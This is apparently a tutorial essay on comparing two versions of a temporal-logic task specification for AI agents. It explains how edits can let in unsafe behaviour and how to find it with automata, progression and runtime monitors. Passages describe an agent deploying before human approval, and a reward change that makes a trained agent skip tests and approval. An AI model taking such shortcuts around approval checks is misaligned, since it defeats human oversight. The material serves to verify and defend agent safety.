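# Comparing an original and a revised temporal-logic task specification: finding newly allowed behaviours and rechecking safety

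## What a temporal-logic task permits and what a revision can change

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how simple facts may change over time, including which must always hold, which must hold at some point, and which must wait for others. Computer scientists first used it to specify concurrent programs, and engineers now also use it to state what an AI agent must do and must never do. A task written in LTL permits some courses of events and forbids the rest, and editing the task can change which ones it permits. Comparing an old version with a new one means finding which courses of events have become permitted or forbidden, and whether any of them is dangerous.

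*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor that checks each tool call a language-model agent proposes against temporal formulas. One example rule requires an approval to occur, forbids refunds before it, and caps a refund at $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, the monitor blocks the call. On SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, the monitor raised the share of forbidden tasks that the agent correctly left undone from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%. These figures measure how well the monitor enforces the rules it has, and it would enforce a badly edited rule just as reliably.

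### Facts, traces and formulas

An atomic proposition is a basic fact that is true or false at each step. The examples here mostly use two: *a*, a human gives approval at this step, and *d*, a deployment happens at this step. A trace is a sequence of steps, each written as the set of atomic propositions true at that step. For example, {a};{d} is a trace with approval at the first step and deployment at the second, and ∅ is a step at which no atomic proposition is true.

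Formulas combine such facts with "and" (∧), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and four temporal operators:

- X d (next): a deployment happens at the next step.
- F d (eventually): a deployment happens now or at some later step.
- G ¬d (always): no deployment happens now or at any later step.
- ¬d U a (until): approval comes at some step, and no deployment happens before that step.

People misread the until operator, so it needs an exact definition. The formula φ U ψ holds at position i of a trace when ψ holds at some position j ≥ i and φ holds at every position k with i ≤ k < j. The formula ¬d U a therefore requires approval to happen eventually, and an agent that waits forever for approval without deploying does not satisfy it. Since φ need not hold at position j, the one-step trace {a,d}, where approval and deployment happen together, does satisfy ¬d U a.

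Standard LTL describes infinite traces, which suit a system that runs indefinitely. Many agent tasks end, and these can be specified in LTLf, which uses the same syntax but interprets it over finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that this choice can change what a formula means. If a stands for approval, then over infinite traces G F a requires approval to recur forever, while F G a requires it to become permanent at some point. Over non-empty finite traces, both formulas mean only that approval holds at the last step. Replacing one formula with the other therefore changes a task defined over infinite traces but not one defined over finite traces.

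The language of a specification φ, written L(φ), is the set of all traces that satisfy it. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) define two formulas as equivalent when their languages are equal, and one formula as implying another when the first's language is a subset of the second's.

### Machines that read traces

Software cannot list an infinite set of traces, so it works with a machine that recognises them, which for finite traces is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA for F d has two states. It starts in "not yet", moves to "done" at the first step containing d, stays there, and accepts the trace if it ends in "done". Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly its language, but De Giacomo and Vardi point out that the converse fails. For example, a DFA can accept exactly the traces of even length, but no LTLf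 formula defines that set.

Infinite traces have no last step, so a Büchi automaton accepts a trace when some run on it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For G F a, the automaton only needs to enter an accepting state whenever approval holds. A lasso describes an infinite trace in finite notation, as a finite beginning followed by a loop repeated for ever. The automaton for G F a rejects the lasso in which approval occurs once, followed by {d} for ever, but accepts if the loop is {a};{d} instead.

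Reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by collecting rewards, often uses a third sort of machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as one that has finitely many states, moves between them according to the facts true at each step, and outputs rewards. In the paper's office-robot example, the machine stays in one state until the robot picks up coffee, then gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the office. If the robot steps on a decoration along the way, the episode ends with no reward. A separate labelling function determines which facts are true after each action. A DFA only accepts or rejects a trace, as *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) stresses, whereas a reward machine outputs numbers. It therefore makes sense to ask what a reward machine "permits" only after someone has fixed which rewards count as success.

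A model checker uses these automata to find out whether a system satisfies φ. It builds an automaton for ¬φ, runs it in step with the system, and searches for a trace that both allow. For a script that deploys and then asks for approval, and the formula ¬d U a, the search finds the trace {d};{a}. If an exhaustive search finds no such trace, the formula holds. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents before anyone runs them. Its tool extracts the workflow graph from an agent framework, pairs the graph's nodes with the states of a DFA, and explores every reachable pair. In a benchmark of 18 workflows that the researchers built themselves, 55% violated a policy requiring a human check. This figure shows what the tool can detect but doesn't measure how common the fault is in practice.

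In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi treats both programs and specifications as descriptions of languages, so this method can also compare two specifications. If the revised task replaces the program and the original task serves as the specification, the search for a violating trace becomes a search for behaviour that the revised task allows and the original does not.

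### An edit that drops the order

A software agent has the task

(¬d U a) ∧ F d

over finite traces: no deployment before approval, and eventually a deployment. An editor finds this hard to read and simplifies it to

F a ∧ F d.

Both versions require an approval and a deployment, but the revised version no longer requires them in that order. It permits {d};{a}, in which the agent deploys first and collects its approval afterwards.

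With two facts, there are four possible steps and therefore 16 two-step traces. The old task permits seven of these traces. The new task permits nine, adding {d};{a} and {d};{a,d}. Xiao and colleagues define online enforcement as blocking a call only when no continuation could still satisfy the task. A monitor following this rule would block a deployment before approval under the old task but allow it under the new one, because approval could still arrive.

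Whether any of this is unsafe depends on facts that appear in neither formula. Suppose the agent's environment has a third fact, *b*, meaning that a backup exists. This fact is false before the first approval and true from that approval onward. Approvals and deployments can otherwise happen at any time. An environment model is a transition system that records such regularities, and a trace is feasible if the model can produce it. Here {d};{a,b} is feasible, but {a};{d} is not, because *b* must be true from the first approval onward.

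The safety invariant, which must hold at every step whatever the task, is G(d → b), meaning never deploy without a backup. It always holds under the old task, because no deployment precedes approval and there is a backup from the first approval onwards. But the task itself doesn't mention a backup. The old wording kept the agent safe only because approval happened to create one, and an editor reading the formula alone could not know that requiring approval before deployment also ensured a backup.

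### Permission and conformance

"Is it still safe?" can mean two different things here. The permission question asks whether every feasible trace permitted by the task satisfies the safety invariant. With E for the environment model and L(E) for its feasible traces, that is

L(E) ∩ L(task) ⊆ L(G(d → b)).

The answer is yes for the old task but no for the new one, with {d};{a,b} as a counterexample. The answer also depends on the environment E. Without it, backups may come and go freely, so {a};{d} becomes possible and even the old task fails.

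A particular agent or controller M conforms to the task specification if the task permits every behaviour of M, that is, if L(M) ⊆ L(task). This is the standard model-checking problem of verifying an implementation against a formula, which *LTL Model Checking* (Tripakis, 2019) sets out for infinite traces.

Neither answer determines the other. An agent that always waits for approval and then deploys conforms to both versions, and it remains safe after the edit even though the permission answer changes from yes to no. An agent that never deploys conforms to neither version but never violates the invariant. If M stays within the environment model and conforms to the task, and the task permits only safe traces, then every trace of M is safe. This argument needs both answers to be yes. A revision can also change the two answers in opposite directions, so a report of "still safe" must state which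 question it answers.

Conformance is also a problem in practice. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Xiao and colleagues checked recorded runs of Claude 3.7, by now an old model. It reached the right outcome on all four attempts for 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but there was no task on which all four attempts also followed every procedural rule. One fairly minor rule accounts for much of this result. The policies forbid combining a message to the user and a tool call in the same turn, and 97% to 99% of the successful runs did so.

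### Loosened, tightened, incomparable

The language difference between two versions is the set of traces that one permits and the other forbids. It consists of "new minus old", the newly allowed behaviours, and "old minus new", the newly forbidden ones. A difference trace is a single trace from either part, shown as evidence.

A revision loosens the task if only new minus old has members, and tightens it if only old minus new does. If both sets have members, the versions are incomparable. If both are empty, the versions are equivalent, even if they are written differently. The table shows four revisions of the old deployment task, which has seven two-step traces. The extra condition G ¬(a ∧ d) forbids approving and deploying in the same step.

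| Revised task | Two-step traces permitted | Gained | Lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F a ∧ F d | 9 | 2 | 0 | loosened |
| (¬d U a) ∧ F d ∧ G ¬(a ∧ d) | 1 | 0 | 6 | tightened |
| F a ∧ F d ∧ G ¬(a ∧ d) | 2 | 1 | 6 | incomparable |
| ¬d U (a ∧ F d) | 7 | 0 | 0 | equivalent |

Counts at one length are not enough to establish the last column. One gained trace and one lost trace are enough to prove that two tasks are incomparable. "Loosened" also means that no trace of any length has been lost, which needs an argument. The editor's version loses none because until already requires an approval eventually, so every trace that satisfied the old task contains both an approval and a deployment. In the bottom row, if no deployment precedes the approval, the required deployment must come with the approval or after it, so the two formulas agree.

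Comparing the texts would have helped little here. The editor let in unsafe behaviour by replacing one clause, whereas the version in the bottom row moves a bracket and nests one operator inside another without changing what is allowed. *A Manifesto for Semantic Model Differencing* (Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe, 2014) makes the general point about software models that nearly identical texts can differ widely in meaning and very different texts can mean the same. In one example, a company revises its hiring workflow so that everyone receives a key card. The revised workflow is incomparable with the original. A later fix tightens it by removing the case in which a new employee joins a project before having a card to enter the building, which is again an error of order that a trace exposes.

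A text comparison also ignores the environment. Roy and Huang's experiments include a simulated taxi, for which the formulas "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger, and after that deliver" have different languages. Yet the same feasible taxi traces satisfy both, because delivery requires a pickup. This can't be seen from the formulas alone, just as the backup can't be seen from the deployment task. A text comparison still shows a reviewer where the edit was made, and Maoz and colleagues want semantic comparison to be used alongside it.

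### The order of work

The comparison first puts both versions into a common vocabulary and a common kind of trace, because the old behaviours can't meaningfully be subtracted from the new ones otherwise. It then computes the newly allowed behaviours, keeps those the environment can produce, and tests them against the safety invariant. Because someone has to read the result, the next step is to choose which difference traces to show. The earlier verification work is then reviewed to find which old verdicts still hold and which stored proofs or counterexamples can make a fresh run unnecessary. Specifications that state assumptions about their environment need separate handling, because weakening an assumption makes the task stricter. The last steps are to check whether a reported "no difference" or "still safe" is reliable, and to ask how much even a correct comparison can establish.

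## Putting the two versions into comparable form

The two versions of the deployment task needed no preparation because both used the facts *a* and *d*, both described finite traces, and the agent had not started before the edit. Many real revisions do not meet one of these conditions, but comparison software will usually still return an answer.

### A shared vocabulary

Suppose the editor adds an emergency flag *e* and lets the agent deploy once a human approves or the flag is up:

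(¬d U (a ∨ e)) ∧ F d.

Traces of the new version list three facts, but those of the old version list only two. We can make them comparable by reading the old version over all three facts and leaving *e* unconstrained, so that each old step corresponds to two steps, one where *e* is true and one where it is false. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) formalises this technique, called alphabet equalization, in the proof assistant Coq. Projection deletes the extra variables, and inverse projection gives every trace over the larger set of variables whose projection is in the original specification.

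Over three facts, the old task's seven two-step traces become 28 of the 64 possible ones, because *e* can be true or false at each step. The new task allows those 28 and 11 more, so the edit loosens the task. The shortest newly allowed trace has a single step, {d,e}, in which the agent deploys during an emergency without approval.

If the old version never mentions a fact, the comparison should let that fact be either true or false. Treating it as false would leave the old task permitting only seven of the 64 traces, and the comparison would report 32 new behaviours instead of 11. The extra 21 are properly approved deployments during which the flag happened to be up. *Perspicuity and Granularity in Refinement* (2011) discusses a similar reading for program operations, where an operation missing from a specification is treated as one that can never run. That is reasonable for operations, which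 a programmer has to build, but not for a flag that the surroundings can raise whether or not the task mentions it.

Deleting *e* from the new version is worse, whichever of two methods is used. The first keeps a two-fact trace if some setting of the flag would satisfy the new task. This leaves only F d, with 12 two-step traces, and approval seems to have disappeared from the task. The second, which the Coq paper calls "strong projection", keeps a trace only if every setting of the flag would satisfy the new task. This leaves exactly the old task, so the comparison shows no difference. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024), which applies the same operations to simulations of automated driving, cautions against reversing an inverse projection because the mapping is not one-to-one.

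Sometimes a revision splits an existing fact instead of adding one. *Perspicuity and Granularity in Refinement* gives the example of a "move" operation on a grid splitting into "moveNorth", "moveEast" and so on. If the new deployment task distinguishes staging from production, the old *d* has to become "staging or production" before the comparison. The shared vocabulary also needs the facts in the safety invariant and the environment model, such as the backup *b*, even if neither version of the task mentions them.

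The worst case is a fact that keeps its name but changes its meaning. Suppose *a* used to be true when the engineer on duty pressed a button, but after an upgrade it is true when any message in the team's channel contains the word "approved". Because the formula is unchanged, every later step of the comparison will find no difference, even though the agent can now deploy without the engineer pressing the button. The fix is to give the new meaning a new name, *a′*, and treat it as an added fact. The old task with *a* and the new one with *a′* are then incomparable, unless every press of the button also posts such a message. In that case the revision is a loosening, and {a′,d} is a one-step difference trace.

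Software can catch only part of this. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) translates English requirements into LTLf by having language models propose several formulas and comparing the formulas' automata. It uses a fixed library that pairs each proposition with a description, and it rejects any formula containing a name outside the library before comparing automata, which takes more computation. This check catches invented and misspelt names but would miss a description that had changed between two versions of the library, so a reviewer should compare the libraries too.

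Even if a proposition's description stays the same, the sensor that detects it may change. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) points out that formal task languages depend on a labelling function grounded in the environment, and that real labelling functions make mistakes. In the mining example of *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), an agent wrongly believes it has dug up gold, heads for the depot and fails its task. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses separate symbols for the perfect labelling function and the noisy one. The distinction is useful here because comparing formulas shows only what they permit when the labels are right. If a new detector reports approvals that nobody gave, the agent's behaviour changes but the language difference stays empty.

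### Finite or infinite traces, and the length of a step

Both versions also need the same reading, over finite or over infinite traces. Saha and colleagues give an extreme case of a formula whose meaning depends on it, written here with *a*:

a ∧ G(a → (X ¬a ∧ X X a)).

Suppose a specification requires approval at the first step and, after each approval, another one two steps later. An infinite trace satisfies it if approval comes at every other step, starting with the first. No finite trace can satisfy it, because the last approval would have to be followed by another.

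An empty language can make a comparison misleading because all empty languages are equal. Suppose a revision changes "every other step" to "every third step", written in the same style. The two versions have no infinite trace in common, but over finite traces both are empty, so a tool that assumes finite traces will correctly report that they are equivalent. Checking that each version permits at least one trace before comparing them catches this problem.

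The next operator, X, causes the fault in this formula because over finite traces it requires a next step to exist. LTLf also has a weak next, which holds automatically at the last step. Replacing every X in the formula with weak next gives "every other step for as long as the trace lasts", which is probably what the writer wanted. For the same reason, rewriting ¬X d as X ¬d can change a specification's meaning over finite traces, although the two are equivalent over infinite ones. A one-step trace satisfies ¬X d but not X ¬d.

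When Saha and colleagues moved four existing benchmarks from LTL to LTLf, they removed 18 sentence-formula pairs, 5.7% of the total. Some no longer meant the same thing over finite traces, and others were already wrong or trivial, so the change of semantics caused at most that share of pairs to fail. The requirements are short and simple (one of the four sets averages nine words per entry), and longer ones could fail more often.

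For many formulas the choice makes no difference. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) identifies classes of formulas whose equivalences are the same under both readings, such as "eventually P or eventually R" and "eventually (P or R)". The deployment task is also an easy case because both of its versions are co-safety formulas, meaning that any trace that satisfies them has a finite beginning that guarantees satisfaction whatever follows. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) proves that when such a formula evaluates to true on a finite trace, the result is correct and stays true as the trace grows. So {d};{a} followed by any infinite continuation is still a newly allowed behaviour, and the verdict "loosened" also holds for infinite traces.

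The two versions also need the same rule for the empty trace, which has no steps. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) excludes it by definition, while other work on LTLf allows it. If one tool builds the old automaton and another builds the new one, the comparison may return the empty trace as a difference that comes from the tools rather than from a change to the task.

Both versions also need the same definition of a step, which might be one tool call, one turn of a conversation or one second. Suppose the old logs have one step per turn and the new ones have one per tool call. A turn in which the agent deployed and then obtained approval appears in the old logs as {a,d}, which the old task permits, but in the new logs as {d};{a}, which the old task forbids. The coarser step hides the fault that the approval rule exists to prevent. Formulas without X keep their truth value when a step is repeated,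 but those with X count steps, so "deploy at the next step" changes meaning when steps get shorter.

Timestamps avoid some of this trouble. In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, Lanotte (2026) attaches a time to every observation and writes rules such as "B follows A within two to five time units". Changing how often the system takes observations then does not change the deadline, although both versions must still use the same unit of time.

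### Revisions in the middle of a run

If the agent is already working when the edit arrives, part of the trace is fixed, and the useful comparison is between what each version still permits. Formula progression computes this. It takes a formula and one step of history and rewrites the formula into what remains to be satisfied afterwards. A fact becomes "true" or "false" according to the step, "and" and "or" progress part by part, and X φ becomes φ together with the condition that another step exists. Until has the rule

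prog(φ U ψ, s) = prog(ψ, s) ∨ (prog(φ, s) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

Either ψ holds now and the obligation is met, or φ holds now and the whole until formula must hold from the next step. For a longer history, one applies the rules once per step.

Suppose the old task is (¬d U a) ∧ F d and the new one is F a ∧ F d, where a is approval and d is deployment. After the history {a}, both versions leave F d, because approval has happened and deployment has not, so an edit made at this point changes nothing. After the history {d}, the old version can no longer be satisfied, because deployment happened without approval at or before that step. The new version leaves F a, so an edit at this point turns a failed run into one that can still succeed if approval comes later. Anyone reviewing a mid-run edit should therefore check whether the old version had already become false when the edit was made.

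This calculation judges the new version from the start of the run. One could also judge it from the moment it arrives, with or without keeping the old version in force, and the choice changes what the agent still has to do:

| Step before the edit | New version only, judged from the start | New version only, judged from now | Old version from the start and new version from now |
|---|---|---|---|
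| ∅ | F a ∧ F d | F a ∧ F d | (¬d U a) ∧ F d |
| {a} | F d | F a ∧ F d | F a ∧ F d |
| {d} | F a | F a ∧ F d | impossible |
| {a,d} | nothing | F a ∧ F d | F a ∧ F d |

Under either of the last two columns, an agent that already has its approval must obtain a second one, which the editor may not have intended.

De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, study the policy in the last column. Synthesis means computing a strategy that achieves a goal whatever the environment does. In their setting, an agent is carrying out a strategy for an original goal when, after a history *h*, it receives a further goal. It then needs a new strategy that satisfies the original goal over the whole run, including *h*, and the further goal from the present step onward.

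The method builds a DFA for each goal, moves the start of the original goal's DFA to the state it reaches after the history *h*, and combines the two automata into a game between agent and environment. Solving the game yields a strategy or shows that none exists. In the worst case, the method takes time doubly exponential in the size of the goals, as in ordinary LTLf synthesis, but only polynomial in the length of *h*. It detects when the goals conflict but does not determine which one to give up.

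The agent can get the same answer by progression, synthesising a strategy for the progressed original goal together with the new one. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the DFA for the progressed formula is the original DFA with a different start state, so it never needs more states, even though the progressed formula can be exponentially larger than the original. The old deployment task has a DFA with four states: waiting, approved, done and failed. After {a}, the start state becomes "approved". Only "approved" and "done" are reachable from there, so the automaton shrinks to two states.

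De Giacomo and colleagues tested both methods on four families of benchmarks, adding goals one at a time during execution, with a limit of one hour per instance. The method that stored automata and moved their start states added 892 of 1,230 goals, while the one that rewrote formulas and built new automata added 692. On the smallest plant-watering benchmark, the average time per goal was about 9 seconds for the first method and 155 seconds for the second. For comparing two versions of a task, this suggests keeping both DFAs and advancing them as the agent acts. Whenever a revision takes effect, the comparison can start from the pair of states they have reached.

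Keeping the whole old goal is too restrictive if the revision was meant to drop part of it. In *Live Synthesis*, Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger (2021) carry over only the obligations that are still open when the specification is updated. If the old rule was that every request eventually gets a grant, a request made before the update must still get one, but the old rule doesn't apply to later requests. Their example is a satellite that sends instructions to base stations on Mars. When one station breaks down, an engineer can't just delete it from the specification and restart the controller, because another station may still be waiting for an instruction that the old controller was required to send.

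Under this policy, an old safety rule of the form "always not x" ends at the update, so any prohibition that the new version does not repeat is lost. Under the policy of De Giacomo and colleagues, the old rule would stay in force until the original goal was complete. Finkbeiner and colleagues also distinguish an update that must be correct after one known history from an update that must be correct whenever it happens. The second requirement is appropriate for an edit that will reach many running agents at once, because each will be at a different point in its work.

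Lanotte keeps each obligation under the version in force when it arose. Suppose *u* occurs at time 0 and requires a response exactly one time unit later. The old version accepts *v* as the response and the new one accepts *w*. At time 1, *v* is true and *w* is false. If the new version takes effect at time 1 and also governs pending obligations, the agent fails, although it did what the old version required. Without the revision, the same observations would count as a success.

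Switching from the old specification to the new one can also leave a gap when neither applies. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021), on drones that receive a new mission in flight, gives as a standard requirement that the old specification may stop applying only if the new one has started. Restarting a monitor leaves a similar gap because it discards what the monitor has already observed. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (2023) adapts the monitor's automaton in place and keeps its intermediate results, which was over five times faster than redeploying and restarting the monitor.

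### Reward machines as automata

A reward machine outputs numbers, so it has no language until someone constructs one. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, give a construction that loses nothing. Their DFA reads pairs, each made up of the facts at a step and a reward. If the reward is the one the machine would pay at that step, the DFA moves to the machine's next state. If not, it moves to an added sink state and stays there. Every state except the sink accepts, so the DFA accepts exactly the sequences that pair each step with its correct reward, and it has one state more than the reward machine. Two reward machines pay the same rewards on every trace if and only if their DFAs accept the same language. (Xu and colleagues note that two machines may also differ only on sequences the environment cannot produce.)

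Comparing a reward machine with a temporal formula requires a DFA that reads only facts. Xu and colleagues describe a common type of reward machine that is easy to convert. It gives a reward of 1 on entering a final state and 0 otherwise, and it can never return to a final state that it has left. If it also never leaves a final state, treating the final states as accepting gives a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that earn the reward. For other machines, someone must choose a rule, such as "any positive reward counts as success", and the resulting DFA loses any reward information that the rule ignores.

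The conversion loses the size of the rewards, and with it the agent's reason for choosing one permitted trace over another. Suppose an agent can deploy by a five-step route that includes tests, a review and an approval, or by a one-step shortcut that skips them all. The long route gives a reward of 1 at its last step. The shortcut gives a reward of 0.5 in the old machine and 0.9 in the new one. The agent discounts by 0.9 per step, so a reward at step *k* is multiplied by 0.9 to the power *k*.

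| Route | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 0.9⁵ × 1 = 0.59 | 0.9⁵ × 1 = 0.59 |
| One step | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

Both machines reward the same sequences, so the yes/no comparison finds no difference. Yet the best choice flips from the long route to the shortcut, and a well-trained agent will stop asking for approval. The flip happens as soon as the shortcut pays more than about 0.66. (Xu and colleagues leave the first step undiscounted, which makes all four values larger by the same factor and does not affect the ranking.)

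The DFA over pairs detects this change, but it also detects harmless ones. For example, doubling every reward changes every rewarded sequence of pairs but not which choice is best. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) defines an intermediate notion of equivalence. Two machines are order-respecting equivalent if they rank all sequences in the same way, even if their reward values differ, so doubling every reward preserves the equivalence.

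But it also misses the shortcut if applied carelessly. Hsiung and colleagues rank sequences by the machine's final output. By that measure the long route beats the shortcut in both versions, by 1 to 0.5 in the original and 1 to 0.9 in the revision. The order changes only when the ranking uses discounted totals. Even if the ranking of totals stayed the same, behaviour could still change where outcomes are uncertain, because an agent that maximises its expected reward may accept or refuse a gamble depending on how large the rewards are.

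A more direct test computes the best policy under each machine and scores both policies with the same machine. Hsiung and colleagues similarly measure a learned reward machine by regret, the return that an agent loses by training on it instead of on the true machine. In the example, an agent trained on the new machine takes the shortcut and scores 0.45 under the old machine, where the best policy scores 0.59. The edit causes this loss of 0.14 even though it doesn't change the set of rewarded traces.

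## Computing the behaviours that only the new version allows

Once both versions use the same facts and describe the same kind of trace, the newly allowed behaviours are

L(new) \ L(old) = L(new) ∩ (complement of L(old)).

Swapping the two versions in the calculation gives the behaviours that the revision removed. A comparison needs both calculations, because the newly allowed behaviours alone can't show whether the revision loosened the task or made it incomparable with the original. Most of the difficulty lies in computing the complement, which is trivial for a DFA but can produce an enormous result for a Büchi automaton.

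### The deployment task as a product of two automata

The four-state DFA for the old task, (¬d U a) ∧ F d, accepts in "done". The DFA for the new task, F a ∧ F d, also needs four states, which record whether approval, deployment, both or neither has happened. It accepts in "both". The table shows where each step leads. It omits "done", "failed" and "both" because the automata never leave those states.

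| Version | State | ∅ | {a} | {d} | {a,d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | waiting | waiting | approved | failed | done |
| Old | approved | approved | approved | done | done |
| New | neither | neither | approval only | deployment only | both |
| New | approval only | approval only | approval only | both | both |
| New | deployment only | deployment only | both | deployment only | both |

A complete DFA has a transition for every possible step, so it has exactly one run on each trace, and swapping its accepting and non-accepting states gives the complement. For the old task, "waiting", "approved" and "failed" become accepting. Some programs save space by leaving out a state like "failed", since no trace can succeed from there. The DFA is then incomplete, and swapping its states would produce an automaton that has no run on {d};{a}, so the comparison would miss this newly allowed behaviour.

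The product automaton runs both DFAs on the same trace and records the pair of states they are in. There are 16 possible pairs, but only five are reachable:

| Old state, new state | A shortest trace leading there | Old satisfied | New satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting, neither | empty trace | no | no |
| approved, approval only | {a} | no | no |
| done, both | {a,d} | yes | yes |
| failed, deployment only | {d} | no | no |
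| failed, both | {d};{a} | no | yes |

The last pair is the only accepting state for new minus old. A breadth-first search, which tries all traces of one length before any longer ones, reaches it after two steps and returns {d};{a}. An accepting pair for old minus new would combine "done" with a state of the new version other than "both", but no such pair is reachable. The revision therefore loosened the task, since the new version allows every trace that the old one did as well as new ones such as {d};{a}.

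A shortest difference trace never visits the same product state twice, because removing the steps between the two visits would leave a shorter difference trace. If the product has N reachable states, a shortest difference trace therefore has at most N − 1 steps, which is four here. Without building the product, we know only that a shortest difference trace for DFAs with *m* and *n* states has at most *mn* − 1 steps, which is 15 here. Two versions that agree on every trace up to that length agree on all traces, so exhaustive testing could in principle prove them equivalent. But with two facts there are over a billion traces of length 15, and the product has only five states, so searching the states is much better.

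The product can also be used to count the newly allowed traces of each length. The new version adds two of the 16 two-step traces, 14 of the 64 three-step traces and 70 of the 256 four-step traces. The share approaches one third as traces get longer, because the first non-empty step of a long random trace is equally likely to be {a}, {d} or {a,d}, and when it is {d}, an approval almost always follows later.

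If either kind of difference is enough, one search can look for both newly allowed and newly forbidden behaviours by accepting traces that satisfy exactly one version. Since version 2.16, Spot (2026), an open-source library for temporal logic and automata, has tested two deterministic automata for equivalence this way instead of running two inclusion checks. The trace it finds shows a change in only one direction, so classifying the revision as "loosened" still requires a separate search in the other direction.

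### Building only as much as the search needs

When the specifications are given as LTLf formulas, building the two DFAs is usually harder than computing their product. The number of states in a formula's DFA can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, so a program that builds both DFAs first may run out of memory before it can compare them.

Roy and Huang avoid this with formula progression. Their search runs over pairs of progressed formulas and checks at each pair whether the two formulas would hold if the trace stopped there. For the deployment task it starts from

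((¬d U a) ∧ F d, F a ∧ F d).

The step {a} leads to (F d, F d), and {a,d} leads to (true, true). The search goes no further from either pair because identical formulas accept the same continuations. The step {d} leads to (false, F a), and a following {a} leads to (false, true), where the versions differ. The search has then expanded only two of the five pairs. Roy and Huang prove that this method finds a shortest difference trace whenever one exists, and that it always terminates without a resource limit.

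The worst case is still doubly exponential, so the implementation tries short traces first and limits the progression search that follows. It starts with every trace up to the greatest length that keeps the total at or below 5,000. With two facts, that means all 1,365 traces of up to five steps. If the two versions agree on all of them, the progression search starts, with a limit of 100,000 pairs. If the search exceeds this limit, the implementation reports a failure, which does not mean the versions are equivalent.

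*On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that the same idea, building the DFA during the search and only as far as needed, has proved highly effective for computing strategies for LTLf goals when the controller can observe everything.

Adding facts also increases the amount of computation. With *k* facts there are 2ᵏ possible steps, so a program that lists transitions separately needs over a million from every state for 20 facts. Spot 2.14 (June 2025) introduced a translator from LTLf to DFAs that stores all the transitions from a state in one decision diagram, a compact graph that shares repeated cases. Spot can also minimise these DFAs and form their products, including the one that accepts traces satisfying exactly one version. NeuroSTAR, the translation tool by Saha and colleagues, uses difference automata of this kind.

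### Infinite traces: negating the old formula

Swapping accepting and non-accepting states does not complement a Büchi automaton. For example, suppose a two-state automaton for G F a, where a means approval, enters its accepting state whenever a holds and its other state whenever it doesn't. After the swap, it accepts every trace in which approval is absent infinitely often, including the lasso with the loop {a};∅, which the original automaton also accepts. The true complement is F G ¬a, which requires that approval eventually stop permanently. With nondeterministic automata, the swap can also fail because the same trace can have one accepting run and one rejecting run.

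Correct constructions for complementing a Büchi automaton exist, but the resulting automata can be large. Büchi's original construction was doubly exponential, and the best possible ones turn *n* states into 2 to the power O(*n* log *n*) (Doyen and Raskin, 2009, *Antichains for the Automata-Based Approach to Model-Checking*). Li, Turrini and colleagues (2020), in *Proving Non-Inclusion of Büchi Automata based on Monte Carlo Sampling*, use an upper bound of (2*n* + 2)ⁿ × 2ⁿ, which is 160,000 states for a four-state automaton and about 2.8 trillion for an eight-state one.

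A formula makes this construction unnecessary, because ¬old defines exactly the complement of L(old). The comparison becomes a satisfiability test on

new ∧ ¬old.

If no infinite trace satisfies this formula, the revision allows nothing new. Otherwise, the program translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, searches for a reachable loop through an accepting state, and returns the result as a lasso. For the deployment task, it could return {d};{a} followed by ∅ forever. The beginning and the loop together need at most as many steps as the automaton has states. Testing old ∧ ¬new the same way finds the removed behaviours.

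Some differences between infinite-trace specifications never show up in any finite part of a run. Suppose *p* means that a service is running. The old version, F G p, requires the service to run without interruption from some point on. The new version, G F p, only requires it to keep coming back. Then new ∧ ¬old is

G F p ∧ G F ¬p,

and the lasso with the loop {p};∅ satisfies it. The service goes down at every second step and always recovers. In the other direction, old ∧ ¬new would require the service to stay up for ever from some point and also to stay down for ever from some point, which is impossible. The revision therefore loosened the task.

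Yet no finite log of such a service can prove that it satisfies one version and violates the other. After any finite log, the service could stay up for ever, which satisfies both versions, or stay down for ever, which violates both. For the deployment edit, by contrast, the two steps {d};{a} are enough to determine both verdicts. A finite-trace tool could not distinguish a stable service from a flickering one, because F G p and G F p are equivalent over non-empty finite traces.

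The costs of the main steps are as follows, where *m* and *n* are the numbers of states in the automata being combined.

| Step | Finite traces | Infinite traces |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula | DFA, up to doubly exponential size | Büchi automaton, up to exponential size |
| Complement | Swap accepting states of a complete DFA | Negate the formula, or build up to 2 to the power O(*n* log *n*) states |
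| Intersect | Up to *mn* states | Up to 2*mn* states |
| Search | Linear in the size of the product | Linear in the size of the product |

An exponentially large automaton does not necessarily require exponential memory. Doyen and Raskin describe a polynomial translation from LTL to alternating automata, which can require several runs to succeed at once. Testing whether such an automaton accepts anything is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough, but all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

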